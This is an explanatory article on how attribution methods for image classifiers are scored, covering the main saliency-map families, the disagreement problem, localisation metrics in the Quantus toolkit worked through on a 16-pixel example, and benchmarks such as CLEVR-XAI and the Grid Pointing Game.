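# Scoring attribution methods: localisation metrics and the Quantus toolkit

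## What is an attribution method, and why is it hard to say which one is right?

An attribution method assigns each part of an input, such as each pixel of a photograph, a number for how much it contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. People mostly use these methods on neural networks, because they can learn almost nothing from reading a network's parameters directly. A doctor who receives a diagnosis from a network may want to know which part of the scan led to it. An engineer may want to know whether a network recognises boats by the boat itself or by the water around it. Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often produce different results for the same image, so researchers have built metrics to score the methods. Quantus, an open-source Python toolkit, collects many of those metrics.

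Most of this work concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes an image x, computes a class score for each class it can recognise, and predicts the class with the highest score. A network with 1,000 classes computes a score for "tiger cat", one for "boxer" (the dog) and 998 others. An attribution method takes one of these scores, written S(x) below, and gives each pixel a number meant to show how much it contributed to that score. These numbers, arranged in the shape of the image and coloured by size, form an attribution map, or heatmap. Positive numbers usually stand for evidence for the class and negative numbers for evidence against it, though many maps show only the magnitude.

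### The main families

The simplest family uses the gradient, which measures how much S(x) would change if one pixel changed by a tiny amount. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned that the weight on a pixel measures its importance in a linear model, and that a network is almost linear close to any one image. Their saliency map takes the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value across the three colour channels.

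Such maps tend to look noisy. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to many copies of the image, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps. Using more than about 50 copies hardly changes the averaged map. VarGrad takes the variance of the maps instead of their mean.

Gradients have a blind spot, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show it with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit at all, although x alone moved the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a reference image x′ that stands for the absence of evidence, usually an all-black one, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the real image:

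attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions then sum to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness, and in the example x receives the full 1. But the factor in front of the integral means that a pixel with the same value as the reference always gets zero, whatever the network did with it. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) demonstrates this on a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With a black reference image, Integrated Gradients fails to highlight black pixels.

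Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, which produces a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each grid records where in the image a learned pattern occurs. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues average the gradient of the class score over each grid to get its weight, add up the weighted grids and set negative values to zero. The resulting map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used, and has to be stretched to cover the whole image.

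Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output score. At each layer, it divides every neuron's share of the score among the neurons that feed into it, so the total stays the same down to the pixels. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) acknowledge that this constraint does not determine a unique explanation, because many rules for dividing the score satisfy it. One such rule gives every input the same sign as the prediction and so hides all evidence against the prediction.

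Perturbation methods leave the inside of the network alone: they change the image and record what happens to the output.

- **Occlusion** slides a grey square across the image. When Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered a Pomeranian's face but not the ball in the picture, the predicted class changed to "tennis ball".
- **LIME** hides and restores patches of neighbouring pixels (superpixels), fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores, and uses its coefficients as attributions.
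- **RISE** covers the image with many random masks and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave a high class score.
- **SHAP** borrows the Shapley value from game theory, which is a feature's average effect on the output when the features arrive in every possible order. The exact calculation doubles in size with each added feature, so KernelSHAP, a common version, estimates it from a sample of masks.

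All four need something to put where the hidden pixels were, a baseline value, and the choice can alter the map.

### One photograph, two maps

Selvaraju and colleagues apply two attribution methods to the same network's score for the class "tiger cat" on a photograph of a cat and a dog. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, highlights sharp, fine detail on both animals. Grad-CAM highlights a soft patch on the cat.

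Viewers can see where the cat is but not what the network used. Most would therefore pick Grad-CAM, but if the outline of a second animal raised the score for "tiger cat", its tidy patch leaves out part of what the network used. A better argument against Guided Backpropagation is that its map hardly changes when the class switches to "boxer", which can only be seen by comparing the maps for the two classes.

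Smilkov and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with a photograph of a gazelle, whose gradient map was a scatter of bright dots. Those pixels might really have been central to the decision, or the gradient might fluctuate so sharply at small scales that the dots meant nothing. They favoured the second explanation and offered some evidence for it, but they had no ground truth, so they still had to judge SmoothGrad by how coherent its maps looked. This is weak evidence, because a map can look right while containing no information about the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared several attribution maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that has no access to any network, and found some of them strikingly similar.

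To measure the disagreement, we need a statistic that ignores scale, because one method's numbers may be a thousand times larger than another's. Spearman's rank correlation replaces the numbers in each map with their ranks and computes the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Kendall's rank correlation considers every pair of pixels and takes the share of pairs that the two maps order the same way, minus the share that they order oppositely.

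Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, computed Spearman correlations between attribution methods' explanations of ResNet-18, an image classifier. The correlation was 0.001, essentially none, between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, and 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP. These figures exaggerate the contrast, because the second comparison ranks whole superpixels and because LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear model to masked images. Methods this similar can agree when both are wrong. Still, in practice, 21 of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed had often encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

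Later work has done more to explain the disagreement than to remove it. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) traces misreadings of the maps to the choice of baseline value and how people draw the maps. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) reports that the field still has no consensus on what a correct explanation would be.

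It can be hard to say which attribution is right even when the model is fully known. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider a model that multiplies two numbers, with both inputs equal to 1. With (0, 0) as the reference, Integrated Gradients gives each input half the credit. With (1, 0) as the reference, it gives all the credit to the second input. Both answers are correct for the comparison they make. Changing the method can have the same effect. For a model that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with inputs 1 and 3 and a reference of zero, Sundararajan and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients credits the first input with the whole output, while a Shapley calculation splits it evenly. They concede that preferring one result "seems somewhat subjective". Some apparent errors therefore reflect an unstated choice about which question the attribution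 should answer.

### A label for the class, none for the explanation

A classifier is easy to test in principle. Someone labels each test image "cat" or "dog", and the tester counts how often the predictions match the labels. An attribution method cannot be tested this way, because the labels do not include a particular network's reasons for its predictions. Nobody can write those reasons down in advance, since the attribution method is meant to find them.

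Selvaraju and colleagues checked whether Grad-CAM is faithful to the network by comparing its maps with occlusion maps. Over 2,510 images, Grad-CAM had a rank correlation of 0.254 with occlusion, against 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. They concluded that Grad-CAM is the more faithful method. But occlusion is itself an attribution method, with its own arbitrary choice of a grey square, so they measured only how closely each method resembled another candidate, and even Grad-CAM's resemblance was fairly weak.

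It is also hard to tell whether an odd result is the attribution method's fault. Suppose a map for "boat" highlights the water. Either the network relies on the water and the map is correct, or the network relies on the boat and the map is wrong. If the evaluation involves altering the image, the odd result may also come from giving the network a picture unlike anything in its training data. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that told these cases apart.

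Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, turn this into a general argument. They describe evaluation as a chain of three functions. The model turns an image into a prediction, the attribution method turns the image, model and prediction into a map, and the metric turns the map into a score. Predictions can be checked against labels, but no labels exist for the maps. Because the metric takes the map as its input, its score can't be verified either. They call this the Challenge of Unverifiability.

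Nobody can therefore establish a metric's validity, meaning whether it measures what it is supposed to measure, but its reliability can still be tested. A bathroom scale that shows the same weight every morning is reliable even if it is five kilos out, and you can check this consistency without knowing your true weight. Hedström and colleagues built a framework, MetaQuantus, to test metrics for reliability.

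The argument seems sound, but it only rules out certifying a map as correct. A map can still be shown to be wrong, or at least useless for a given purpose. For example, Adebayo and colleagues point out that if a method returns the same map for a trained network and for one with random parameters, it cannot help anyone debug the network. Reaching that conclusion doesn't require knowing the right explanation, so rejecting a method is easier to justify than ranking several.

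### Cows and grass

A classifier trained on photographs in which cows nearly always stand on grass may learn to recognise cows by the grass. When it labels a photograph of a cow in a meadow "cow", one attribution map of that prediction might highlight the animal and another the meadow. The map of the animal has more plausibility, the degree to which a map matches what a person would expect, but less faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what the model actually used. People asked which map is better would probably choose the animal, even though the model relied on the grass. A metric that measures how much of the map falls on the cow would also score that map higher.

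Selvaraju and colleagues describe a real case similar to the imaginary cow classifier. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search engine, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The network did well on other pictures from the same source but reached only 82% accuracy at test time. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was classifying several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training pictures, the retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set. The original errors fit the maps, which is decent evidence that the maps showed something true about the network. It isn't proof, because balancing the training pictures might have helped whatever the maps showed.

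The same paper suggests that faithfulness and interpretability conflict, since a fully faithful explanation would be a complete description of the network, which no one could read. That is a fair point about readability, but plausibility is a separate matter, because a heatmap that highlights grass can be easy to read without being what anyone expected.

### Substitutes for the missing ground truth

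One substitute for a known correct attribution is to have people mark where the object is, either with a bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that encloses it, or with a ground-truth mask, the exact set of pixels where the evidence should lie. A metric then measures how much of the attribution map falls there. This quantifies the judgement that viewers of the cat and dog made by eye, but it assumes that the network used only the object. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, used by Sundararajan and colleagues, Integrated Gradients also highlighted part of the leaf. A metric based on a bounding box would count those pixels as mistakes, even if the leaf helped the network recognise the butterfly and the attribution was therefore correct.

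Researchers can address that weakness with synthetic data. They construct the images themselves, so they know which pixels determine the correct class and can check whether the map finds them. Hedström and colleagues caution that even here the labels may not match the model's own decision process, because the network may not have used the evidence the researchers put in the images.

The last approach ignores location and measures properties that a good map should have. For instance, removing the highlighted pixels should lower the class score, and an imperceptible change to the image should barely alter the map. Quantus sorts these metrics and the location-based ones into six categories. There is no settled way to combine them, and *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of unified evaluation metrics among the difficulties on which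 earlier surveys agree. A map can also have one of these properties without being correct, since a method that returned the same pattern for every image would be perfectly stable.

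## How is a heatmap scored against the position of an object?

To score a heatmap against an annotated object, an evaluator reduces the map to one number per pixel, decides what to do with negative numbers, chooses a box or a mask as the target, and only then applies a formula. The formula has a name, such as the pointing game, but the earlier choices can move the result just as far. A map of 16 pixels is enough to show this:

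```
0  0  1  0
0  4  3  0
0  2  1  0
0  0  5  0
```

The object fills the central 2×2 block, so the target contains the values 4, 3, 2 and 1. The largest value, 5, lies just below the block.

### Three colours, one value

A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, and many attribution methods also return three numbers per pixel. Localisation metrics measure where the attribution lies, regardless of colour channel, so the evaluator has to pool the three numbers into one. Grad-CAM needs no pooling because it already gives one non-negative number per location. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) found no consensus on how to pool, so they tried ten ways on CLEVR-XAI, their benchmark of computer-generated scenes.

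The way the colour channels are pooled can change which pixels rank highest, as well as how far ahead they are. Take a pixel with an attribution of +4 for red, −3 for green and 0 for blue. Adding the channels gives 1, taking the largest absolute value gives 4, adding the absolute values gives 7, and adding the squares gives 25. A second pixel with 1 in every channel scores higher than the first if we add the channels (3 against 1), but lower if we take the largest absolute value (1 against 4).

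Arras and colleagues kept whichever pooling gave the highest score for each combination of attribution method and metric. Sums of squares generally worked best for relevance mass accuracy and the largest absolute value for relevance rank accuracy, two metrics defined below. This shows every method at its best, which is a reasonable basis for comparison, but it makes the scores optimistic. They concede that someone explaining a real prediction usually has no such metric to tune against. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) used the largest absolute value for gradient maps and reports that the mean gave worse results.

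### Negative numbers

Suppose that the 5 below the object is really −5. The evaluator now has three options:

- **Take absolute values.** The map adds up to 16 as before, and the object holds 10/16 = 0.63 of it.
- **Set negative values to zero.** The map adds up to 11, and the object holds 10/11 = 0.91.
- **Keep the signs.** The map adds up to 6, and the object's "share" is 10/6 = 1.67, which isn't a share of anything.

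Any score based on shares therefore needs a map without negative numbers, and the two ways of getting one give quite different answers here.

Whether to take absolute values or set negative values to zero depends on what the sign means. In a picture of a cat and a dog, a map for "cat" may give the dog negative values because the dog lowers the score for "cat". Taking absolute values would then penalise the method for correctly identifying the dog's effect. But a negative gradient only means that brightening the pixel would lower the score, which can easily happen on a dark part of the cat itself. Taking absolute values makes more sense for raw gradients, since setting the negative ones to zero would remove part of the cat from the map.

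### Box or mask

A bounding box is quicker to draw than a mask, but it usually includes some background. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) gives the example of an aeroplane taking off. The aeroplane is slim and tilted, so an upright box around it contains a lot of sky, and attribution on that sky counts as attribution on the aeroplane.

Zhang and colleagues used boxes for the photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007 and masks for those in COCO. They also widened every target by 15 pixels, because one of the methods they tested produced maps only 7 cells across on the shorter side, which is too coarse to place a peak precisely. The margin makes the comparison fairer to coarse maps, but it also counts some near misses as hits.

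### The formulas

Below, Rₚ is the attribution of pixel p after pooling, N is the number of pixels in the image, M is the marked region and |M| is the number of pixels in it. In the example, N = 16 and |M| = 4.

**Pointing game.** Zhang and colleagues look only at the pixel with the highest attribution. If it lies on any marked object of the class in question, they count a hit, and otherwise a miss:

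accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

They compute this for each class and average over the classes. The evaluator tells the attribution method which class to explain, so the score does not depend on whether the network classified the image correctly. In the example, the highest value is the 5 below the object, so it counts as a miss.

Zhang and colleagues favoured the pointing game partly because it needs little processing of the maps, although they blurred the gradient and LRP maps slightly, which improved those maps' scores. But the score depends on only one pixel in each map. Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022) show a map for "zebra" and a map for "person" that both score 100% in the pointing game, although the zebra map has 61.6% of its attribution on the right class and the person map only 14.7%.

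**Relevance mass accuracy.** Arras and colleagues divide the attribution inside the mask by the attribution in the whole image:

mass accuracy = (sum of Rₚ over M) / (sum of Rₚ over all N pixels)

The example gives 10/16 = 0.63. This score uses the whole map but doesn't measure how attribution is spread within the object. A map with all its attribution on one whisker of a cat would score the maximum of 1.

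**Attribution localisation.** PyPI, the public index of Python packages, describes this metric on its page for Quantus as the positive attribution inside the object divided by all positive attribution:

attribution localisation = (sum of max(Rₚ, 0) over M) / (sum of max(Rₚ, 0) over all N pixels)

On a map without negative numbers, this formula equals mass accuracy, so the example again gives 0.63. Unlike mass accuracy, it specifies how to treat negative numbers, which represent evidence against the class. It ignores them, even where they lie on the object. A size-weighted variant multiplies the result by N / |M| to correct for large objects collecting more attribution by chance. In the example, that gives 0.625 × 16/4 = 2.5, so the object has 2.5 times the attribution expected for its size.

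**Relevance rank accuracy.** Arras and colleagues take the K pixels with the highest attribution, where K is the size of the mask, and count how many lie inside it:

rank accuracy = |top K pixels ∩ M| / K, with K = |M|

The top four values in the example are 5, 4, 3 and 2, and three of them are inside the mask, so the score is 3/4. Rank accuracy ignores the size of the values and everything below the K-th place. It also becomes arbitrary for very sparse maps. If only two pixels have any attribution and the mask has four, the other two places go to pixels tied at zero, and which pixels get them depends on how the software breaks ties.

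**Top-k intersection.** Theiner, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2021), in *Interpretable Semantic Photo Geolocation*, use the same count but fix k in advance:

top-k intersection = |top k pixels ∩ M| / k

With k = 1 this is the pointing game on a single image, and with k = |M| it is rank accuracy. With k = 2 the example gives 1/2, because 5 is outside the mask and 4 is inside it. Theiner and colleagues set k to 1,000. Because k stays the same whatever the size of the object, no map can score above 0.4 if the mask has only 400 pixels.

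They too divide by the region's share of the image, and call the result concept influence. A value of 1 or less means that the top pixels are no more common in the region than elsewhere. They leave out regions covering less than 5% of the image, which they treat as irrelevant or noisy. Leaving these out also caps the score at 20.

**Area under the ROC curve.** This score treats the heatmap as a detector of object pixels. The evaluator lowers a threshold from the highest value to the lowest and records, at each step, what share of the object's pixels lies above it and what share of the other pixels does. Plotting one share against the other gives the ROC curve. The area underneath equals the chance that a random pixel from inside the mask has a higher value than a random pixel from outside, with ties counting half:

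ROC area = (pairs ordered correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / (|M| × (N − |M|))

The example has 4 × 12 = 48 pairs. Each of the values 4, 3 and 2 is greater than every outside pixel except the 5, which makes 33 pairs. The 1 inside the mask exceeds ten zeros and ties with the 1 above the object, which adds 10.5. The area is 43.5/48 = 0.91.

Like the other scores based on order, the ROC area ignores how large the values are, and background pixels that are easy to rank below the object can inflate it. Adding a ring of blank pixels around the map raises the area to 0.96, even though the object is unchanged and mass and rank accuracy stay the same. The area also depends on the signs of the values, which Quantus keeps by default for this score. If the 5 were −5, the area would be 0.99 with the signs and 0.91 with absolute values.

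**Intersection over union (IoU).** To compute this, the evaluator keeps only the pixels above a threshold and compares the resulting patch T with the target:

IoU = |T ∩ M| / |T ∪ M|

*Grad-CAM++* (2017), which presents a variant of Grad-CAM, rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 before applying the threshold. At a threshold of 0.25, our example keeps the pixels with values 5, 4, 3 and 2. Three of these pixels are inside the mask, and the kept pixels and mask together cover five pixels, so IoU is 3/5. At a threshold of 0.5, it drops to 2/5. IoU treats all pixels above the threshold the same, and it gives a lower score to a map that covers only part of the object. Arras and colleagues object to this lower score because a classifier may well rely on only part of an object, such as a cat's face.

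Quantus implements all of these metrics except IoU. Its notebook *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics.ipynb* lists seven localisation metrics: the other six above and Focus, which uses mosaics of several images and belongs with the tests in the next section. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023) counted six localisation metrics when they presented the toolkit in *Quantus*, and allowed the target to be a box, a mask or one cell of a grid.

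### Extending the target by one row

Suppose a second annotator draws a box that reaches one row further down, perhaps to include the object's shadow. The target is now three rows high and two columns wide, and it contains the 5. The network and the heatmap have not changed.

| Score | 2×2 mask | 3×2 box | Expected from a random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | miss | hit | 0.25 / 0.375 |
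| Mass accuracy | 10/16 = 0.63 | 15/16 = 0.94 | 0.25 / 0.375 |
| Size-weighted localisation | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 / 1 |
| Rank accuracy | 3/4 = 0.75 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 0.25 / 0.375 |
| Top-k intersection, k = 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 / 0.375 |
| ROC area | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| IoU, threshold 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.67 | depends on the threshold |

The last column gives the random floor, the score a map unrelated to the model would get by chance, first for the mask and then for the box. For mass accuracy, the floor is the target's share of the image, which is 4/16 = 0.25 for the mask and 6/16 = 0.375 for the box.

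Mass accuracies of 0.94 and 0.63 are both exactly 2.5 times their floors. The first is about 50% higher because the object is about 50% larger. Anyone who compares mass accuracies from two datasets without checking object sizes could mistake this difference for a better attribution method.

Size-weighting removes that effect, but it gives the mask and the box different maximum scores, 4 and 2.67, so a score of 2.5 is mediocre for the mask and nearly perfect for the box. Small objects can also raise an average over many images much more than large ones can. Reporting the plain score next to its floor seems safer.

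With the larger box, most of the other scores rise, but the ROC area falls slightly because the box also includes a pixel with no attribution.

### Extreme pixels

Mass accuracy adds up values, so a single very large one can dominate it. If the 5 below the object becomes 50, the map's total rises to 61 and mass accuracy falls from 0.63 to 10/61 = 0.16, which is below the random floor. Rank accuracy stays at 3/4 and the ROC area doesn't change either, because that pixel already ranked first.

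Pooling can have a similar effect. Squaring every value in the original map lowers mass accuracy to 30/56 = 0.54, because it increases the largest value's share of the total, and that value is outside the box. With the 3×2 box, squaring raises mass accuracy from 0.94 to 0.98. Rank accuracy does not change in either case, since squaring positive numbers keeps them in order. This helps explain why the choice between a sum of squares and its square root affects mass accuracy but not rank accuracy.

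On CLEVR-XAI, Arras and colleagues found that mass accuracy varied more between questions than rank accuracy did, which they attribute to its sensitivity to the few strongest pixels. In their view, rank accuracy reflects the overall order of the pixels while mass accuracy shows where the strongest few are, and they don't treat the sensitivity as a defect.

The choice between mass accuracy and rank accuracy depends on whether the size of an attribution is meaningful. Integrated Gradients divides up a difference in the class score, so a pixel with an attribution of 50 is supposed to account for 50 units of that difference. If that pixel is off the object, mass accuracy should fall. A spike in a raw gradient map may be only local noise, so I expect rank accuracy to be more informative there.

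### From finding objects to judging explanations

These scores come from weakly supervised object detection, the task of finding objects with a network trained only on labels for whole images. For example, the network is trained on many pictures labelled "dog", but the labels don't mark where the dog is. A heatmap for "dog" can help locate it, and Simonyan and colleagues used their saliency maps for this in 2013.

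Zhang and colleagues describe a typical procedure, which they ran on about 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They keep the pixels above some multiple of the map's mean value and draw the tightest box around them. A box whose IoU with the annotated box is below 0.5 counts as an error. They choose the multiple separately for each attribution method, using held-out images.

In our example the mean is 1. The pixel values above the mean are 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the tightest box around those pixels is three rows high and two columns wide. The box's IoU with the central block is 4/6 = 0.67, so the map counts as locating the object, although it was a miss in the pointing game.

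The two tests can also disagree about real methods. Zhang and colleagues' own method, Excitation Backprop, passes the class score back through the network along positive connections only. A contrastive version subtracts the map for "not this class", which leaves mainly the most distinctive part of the object. With GoogLeNet, the contrastive version scored 85.1% in the pointing game on PASCAL VOC 2007, against 79.3% for the original. It did much worse on the ImageNet boxes, with errors on 57.0% of the images against 38.7%. The datasets differ, but Zhang and colleagues give the convincing explanation that a peak on the most distinctive part is ideal for pointing, while a box around that part is too small.

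Neither result is a problem for object detection. Zhang and colleagues write that they want maps that locate objects well, a goal that goes beyond explaining a classifier's decision. A user who wants a box around the dog can judge the map by the box. Explaining why the network classified the image as "dog" is a different task, and Arras and colleagues warn that detection scores are mismatched to it. They designed mass and rank accuracy to be less strict than IoU. The attribution doesn't have to match the object's outline, but most of it still has to lie on the object.

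Other researchers have used almost the same arithmetic to study the network. *Analyzing Classifiers* divides the average attribution outside the box by the average inside:

outside-inside ratio = (mean of Rₚ outside M) / (mean of Rₚ inside M)

For the 4×4 map and the central block, this is 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. According to *Analyzing Classifiers*, a high ratio indicates that the classifier relies heavily on context, such as the water around a boat. Theiner and colleagues similarly wanted to know whether the sky, the ground or a vehicle influenced their network's guess of where a photograph was taken, a task with no single right object to find.

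Using the score this way assumes that the attribution method is accurate, whereas using it to rank methods assumes that the network relied on the object.

### Localisation scores in 2026

Researchers still use these scores to choose between designs. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) adapts LRP to ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier. Its proposed rule for the attention layers scores 0.711 on attribution localisation, and replacing that rule with the ordinary gradient lowers the score to 0.624.

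The scores also apply to video, where the target can be a region in each frame or a stretch of time. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) explains the predictions of VideoMamba, a classifier that processes the patches of all frames as one long sequence. To test where the attribution falls within the frames, the paper uses 300 clips of people handling objects, with boxes around the hands and objects in 4,645 frames. It compares its method, also called READ, with several others, including MambaLRP, a version of LRP for this kind of network.

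On the small version of VideoMamba, MambaLRP's peak attribution falls inside the object's box more often than READ's, giving it a pointing game score of 0.90 against 0.81. READ places a larger share of its positive attribution inside the boxes, with 0.86 against 0.81 for MambaLRP. The same split appears on the other two model sizes, so it is probably not due to chance.

A random map, used as a control, has 0.49 of its attribution inside the boxes, which means that the boxes cover about half of the frame. READ's 0.86 is less than twice the random map's score. A second control, a map that always points to the centre, scores 0.70 in the pointing game, the same as Integrated Gradients.

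To score localisation in time, Trędowicz and colleagues use instructional videos in which annotators have marked when each step begins and ends. Frames replace pixels, and the marked interval replaces the mask. The temporal pointing game checks whether the frame with the most attribution falls within the step. On the small model, it does so in 53% of clips for READ, 47% for MambaLRP and 44% for a random control. The random control ranged from 44% to 52% across the three model sizes, so a gap of a few points on this score means little. The share of attribution within the step is steadier, at 0.60 for READ and 0.55 for MambaLRP, against 0.50 for the random control.

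Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, scored only 18% in the temporal pointing game, far below chance. On these videos and this model, its peak fell on the first frame in 72% of clips. VideoMamba processes that frame last in one of its two passes, just before it reads out the information for its prediction, and Trędowicz and colleagues attribute the first-frame peaks to this order. The low score is therefore probably due more to the order of processing than to the content of the videos.

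## What happens when the correct location is built into the test?

A researcher who constructs the test images has to assume less about whether the network relied on the marked object. If the background is the same in every picture, it can't help the network choose an answer. If part of a picture has no connection to the output, any attribution there is wrong. Each of the following designs guarantees part of what the network could have relied on and leaves the rest as an assumption.

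### Questions about rendered scenes

Arras and colleagues built CLEVR-XAI on CLEVR, an older collection of computer-generated scenes for visual question answering. In this task, a network receives an image and a question about it and picks one of 28 answers. Each of the 10,000 test images shows three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders at random positions on a plain grey surface. The objects come in eight colours, two sizes and two materials, and often partly hide one another.

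The question determines which object matters. "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" is about one object, and another question about the same image may be about a different one. A method that always highlights the middle of the picture, or whatever stands out most, should therefore score poorly.

The masks come from the scene generator. Arras and colleagues rendered every scene a second time with the lights off and a unique colour for each object, which shows exactly which pixels belong to each one. Every question also exists as a short program. For example, one program takes all objects, keeps the tiny cyan spheres, confirms that only one is left, and returns its material. Running a question's program on the generator's record of the scene identifies the target.

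The 39,761 simple questions each have a single target. The 100,000 complex questions can involve counting, comparisons and spatial relations, and the right mask for these is debatable. If the question is how many objects lie to the left of the grey cube, one mask contains only the cube and a wider one adds the objects to its left.

The network was a Relation Network, which extracts a grid of features from the image and processes them in pairs, together with the question. It correctly answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones. Arras and colleagues scored the attribution methods only on correct answers, because the mask marks the object that the question is about, which is the right target only if the network found that object. For example, when asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball, the network wrongly answered "brown". Every attribution map scored 0 on the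 ball, and the maps suggest that the network had used a small brown cylinder instead.

For the simple questions, the average scores were:

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy, targets over 1,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
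| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Random floor | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 to 0.12 |

A random map has low mass accuracy because the average target covers only 428 of the 16,384 pixels. Even Grad-CAM scores about three times as high.

The methods' ranking depends on target size. On large targets, the plain gradient's score rises from 0.49 to 0.82 and overtakes that of Integrated Gradients. The higher floor accounts for only a few points of the increase. Arras and colleagues suggest that questions about large, unobstructed objects are easier for the network. But the network's certainty seems to matter less than object size. When they kept only answers the network gave a probability above 0.99999, the gradient's score rose only to 0.51.

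Low resolution probably explains part of Grad-CAM's poor result. Judging by the layer sizes that Arras and colleagues report, the last convolutional layer produces a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell therefore covers about 330 pixels of the image, while the average small target has 189. They themselves blame the step in which Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole grid, and a later experiment with disconnected images, described below, supports this explanation.

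### Settings chosen on the test itself

Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings, as they did the pooling of the colour channels, by the method's score on these same questions, so the table shows every method at its best.

Integrated Gradients scored best with a uniform reference image in the average colour of the training images, which is grey. With a black reference image, mass and rank accuracy both fell to 0.27. Pixels that match the reference get no attribution, so the grey reference, unlike the black one, removes almost all of the grey background from the map.

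This makes another of the benchmark's results less impressive. Arras and colleagues also used a mask that contains every object in the scene, so that only attribution on the background counts as wrong. With this mask, Integrated Gradients scores 0.97 and LRP 0.96. With a grey reference, Integrated Gradients would do well here even if its gradients were of little use. The reference helps much less with choosing among the objects, which LRP does better. If we divide the average scores, roughly 89% of LRP's attribution on objects lies on the right one, against 73% for Integrated Gradients.

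Other methods are just as sensitive to their settings. SmoothGrad needed 300 noisy copies with very little noise in each, and the settings its inventors recommend would have lowered its mass accuracy by at least 0.10. LRP did best with a rule that passes on only positive contributions, and very poorly with another standard rule applied in every layer. Wojciech Samek, one of the benchmark's three authors, also helped to invent LRP. That is no reason to reject LRP's high score, but an independent team might have divided its tuning effort differently among the methods.

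### Red balls and grey shadows

Even in these scenes, a model could infer the target's shape from its shadow, which lies outside the mask. Colour questions avoid this problem, because a shadow doesn't show whether a ball is red. Arras and colleagues therefore repeated the tuning and scoring on colour questions alone.

LRP rose from 0.85 to 0.87, Integrated Gradients fell from 0.71 to 0.70, and Grad-CAM stayed at 0.09. Guided Backpropagation gained the most, 0.06, and SmoothGrad lost the most, 0.05. If the network had relied heavily on shadows for the other questions, the best methods should have scored noticeably higher on the colour questions. They didn't, so Arras and colleagues conclude that the masks are sound.

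The check is useful but slightly circular, since it uses attribution maps to validate a test of attribution maps. It also doesn't show how the network singled out the target. A network that processes features in pairs may compare the target with its neighbours before it answers, in which case some attribution on a neighbour would be correct. The construction guarantees that the empty background is uninformative and that a colour question requires the target, but not that the network used only the target.

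### Photographs in a grid

Rendered cubes are a long way from photographs. The Grid Pointing Game, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2021, uses real photographs and controls only their arrangement. The evaluator joins n × n photographs of different classes into one image, requests the attribution map for one of the classes, and computes attribution localisation (the share of positive attribution inside the target) for the matching cell:

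Lᵢ = (sum of A⁺ over cell i) / (sum of A⁺ over all n² cells)

Here A⁺ is the positive attribution. Despite its name, the score doesn't depend on the single highest pixel. A map that spreads attribution evenly scores 1/n², which is 0.25 for a 2×2 grid and about 0.11 for a 3×3 grid.

This test needs no hand-drawn boxes, and it counts the background of the correct photograph as a correct location. If a network recognises cows by the grass, an attribution map that highlights the grass can get full marks, as long as the other photographs contain no grass.

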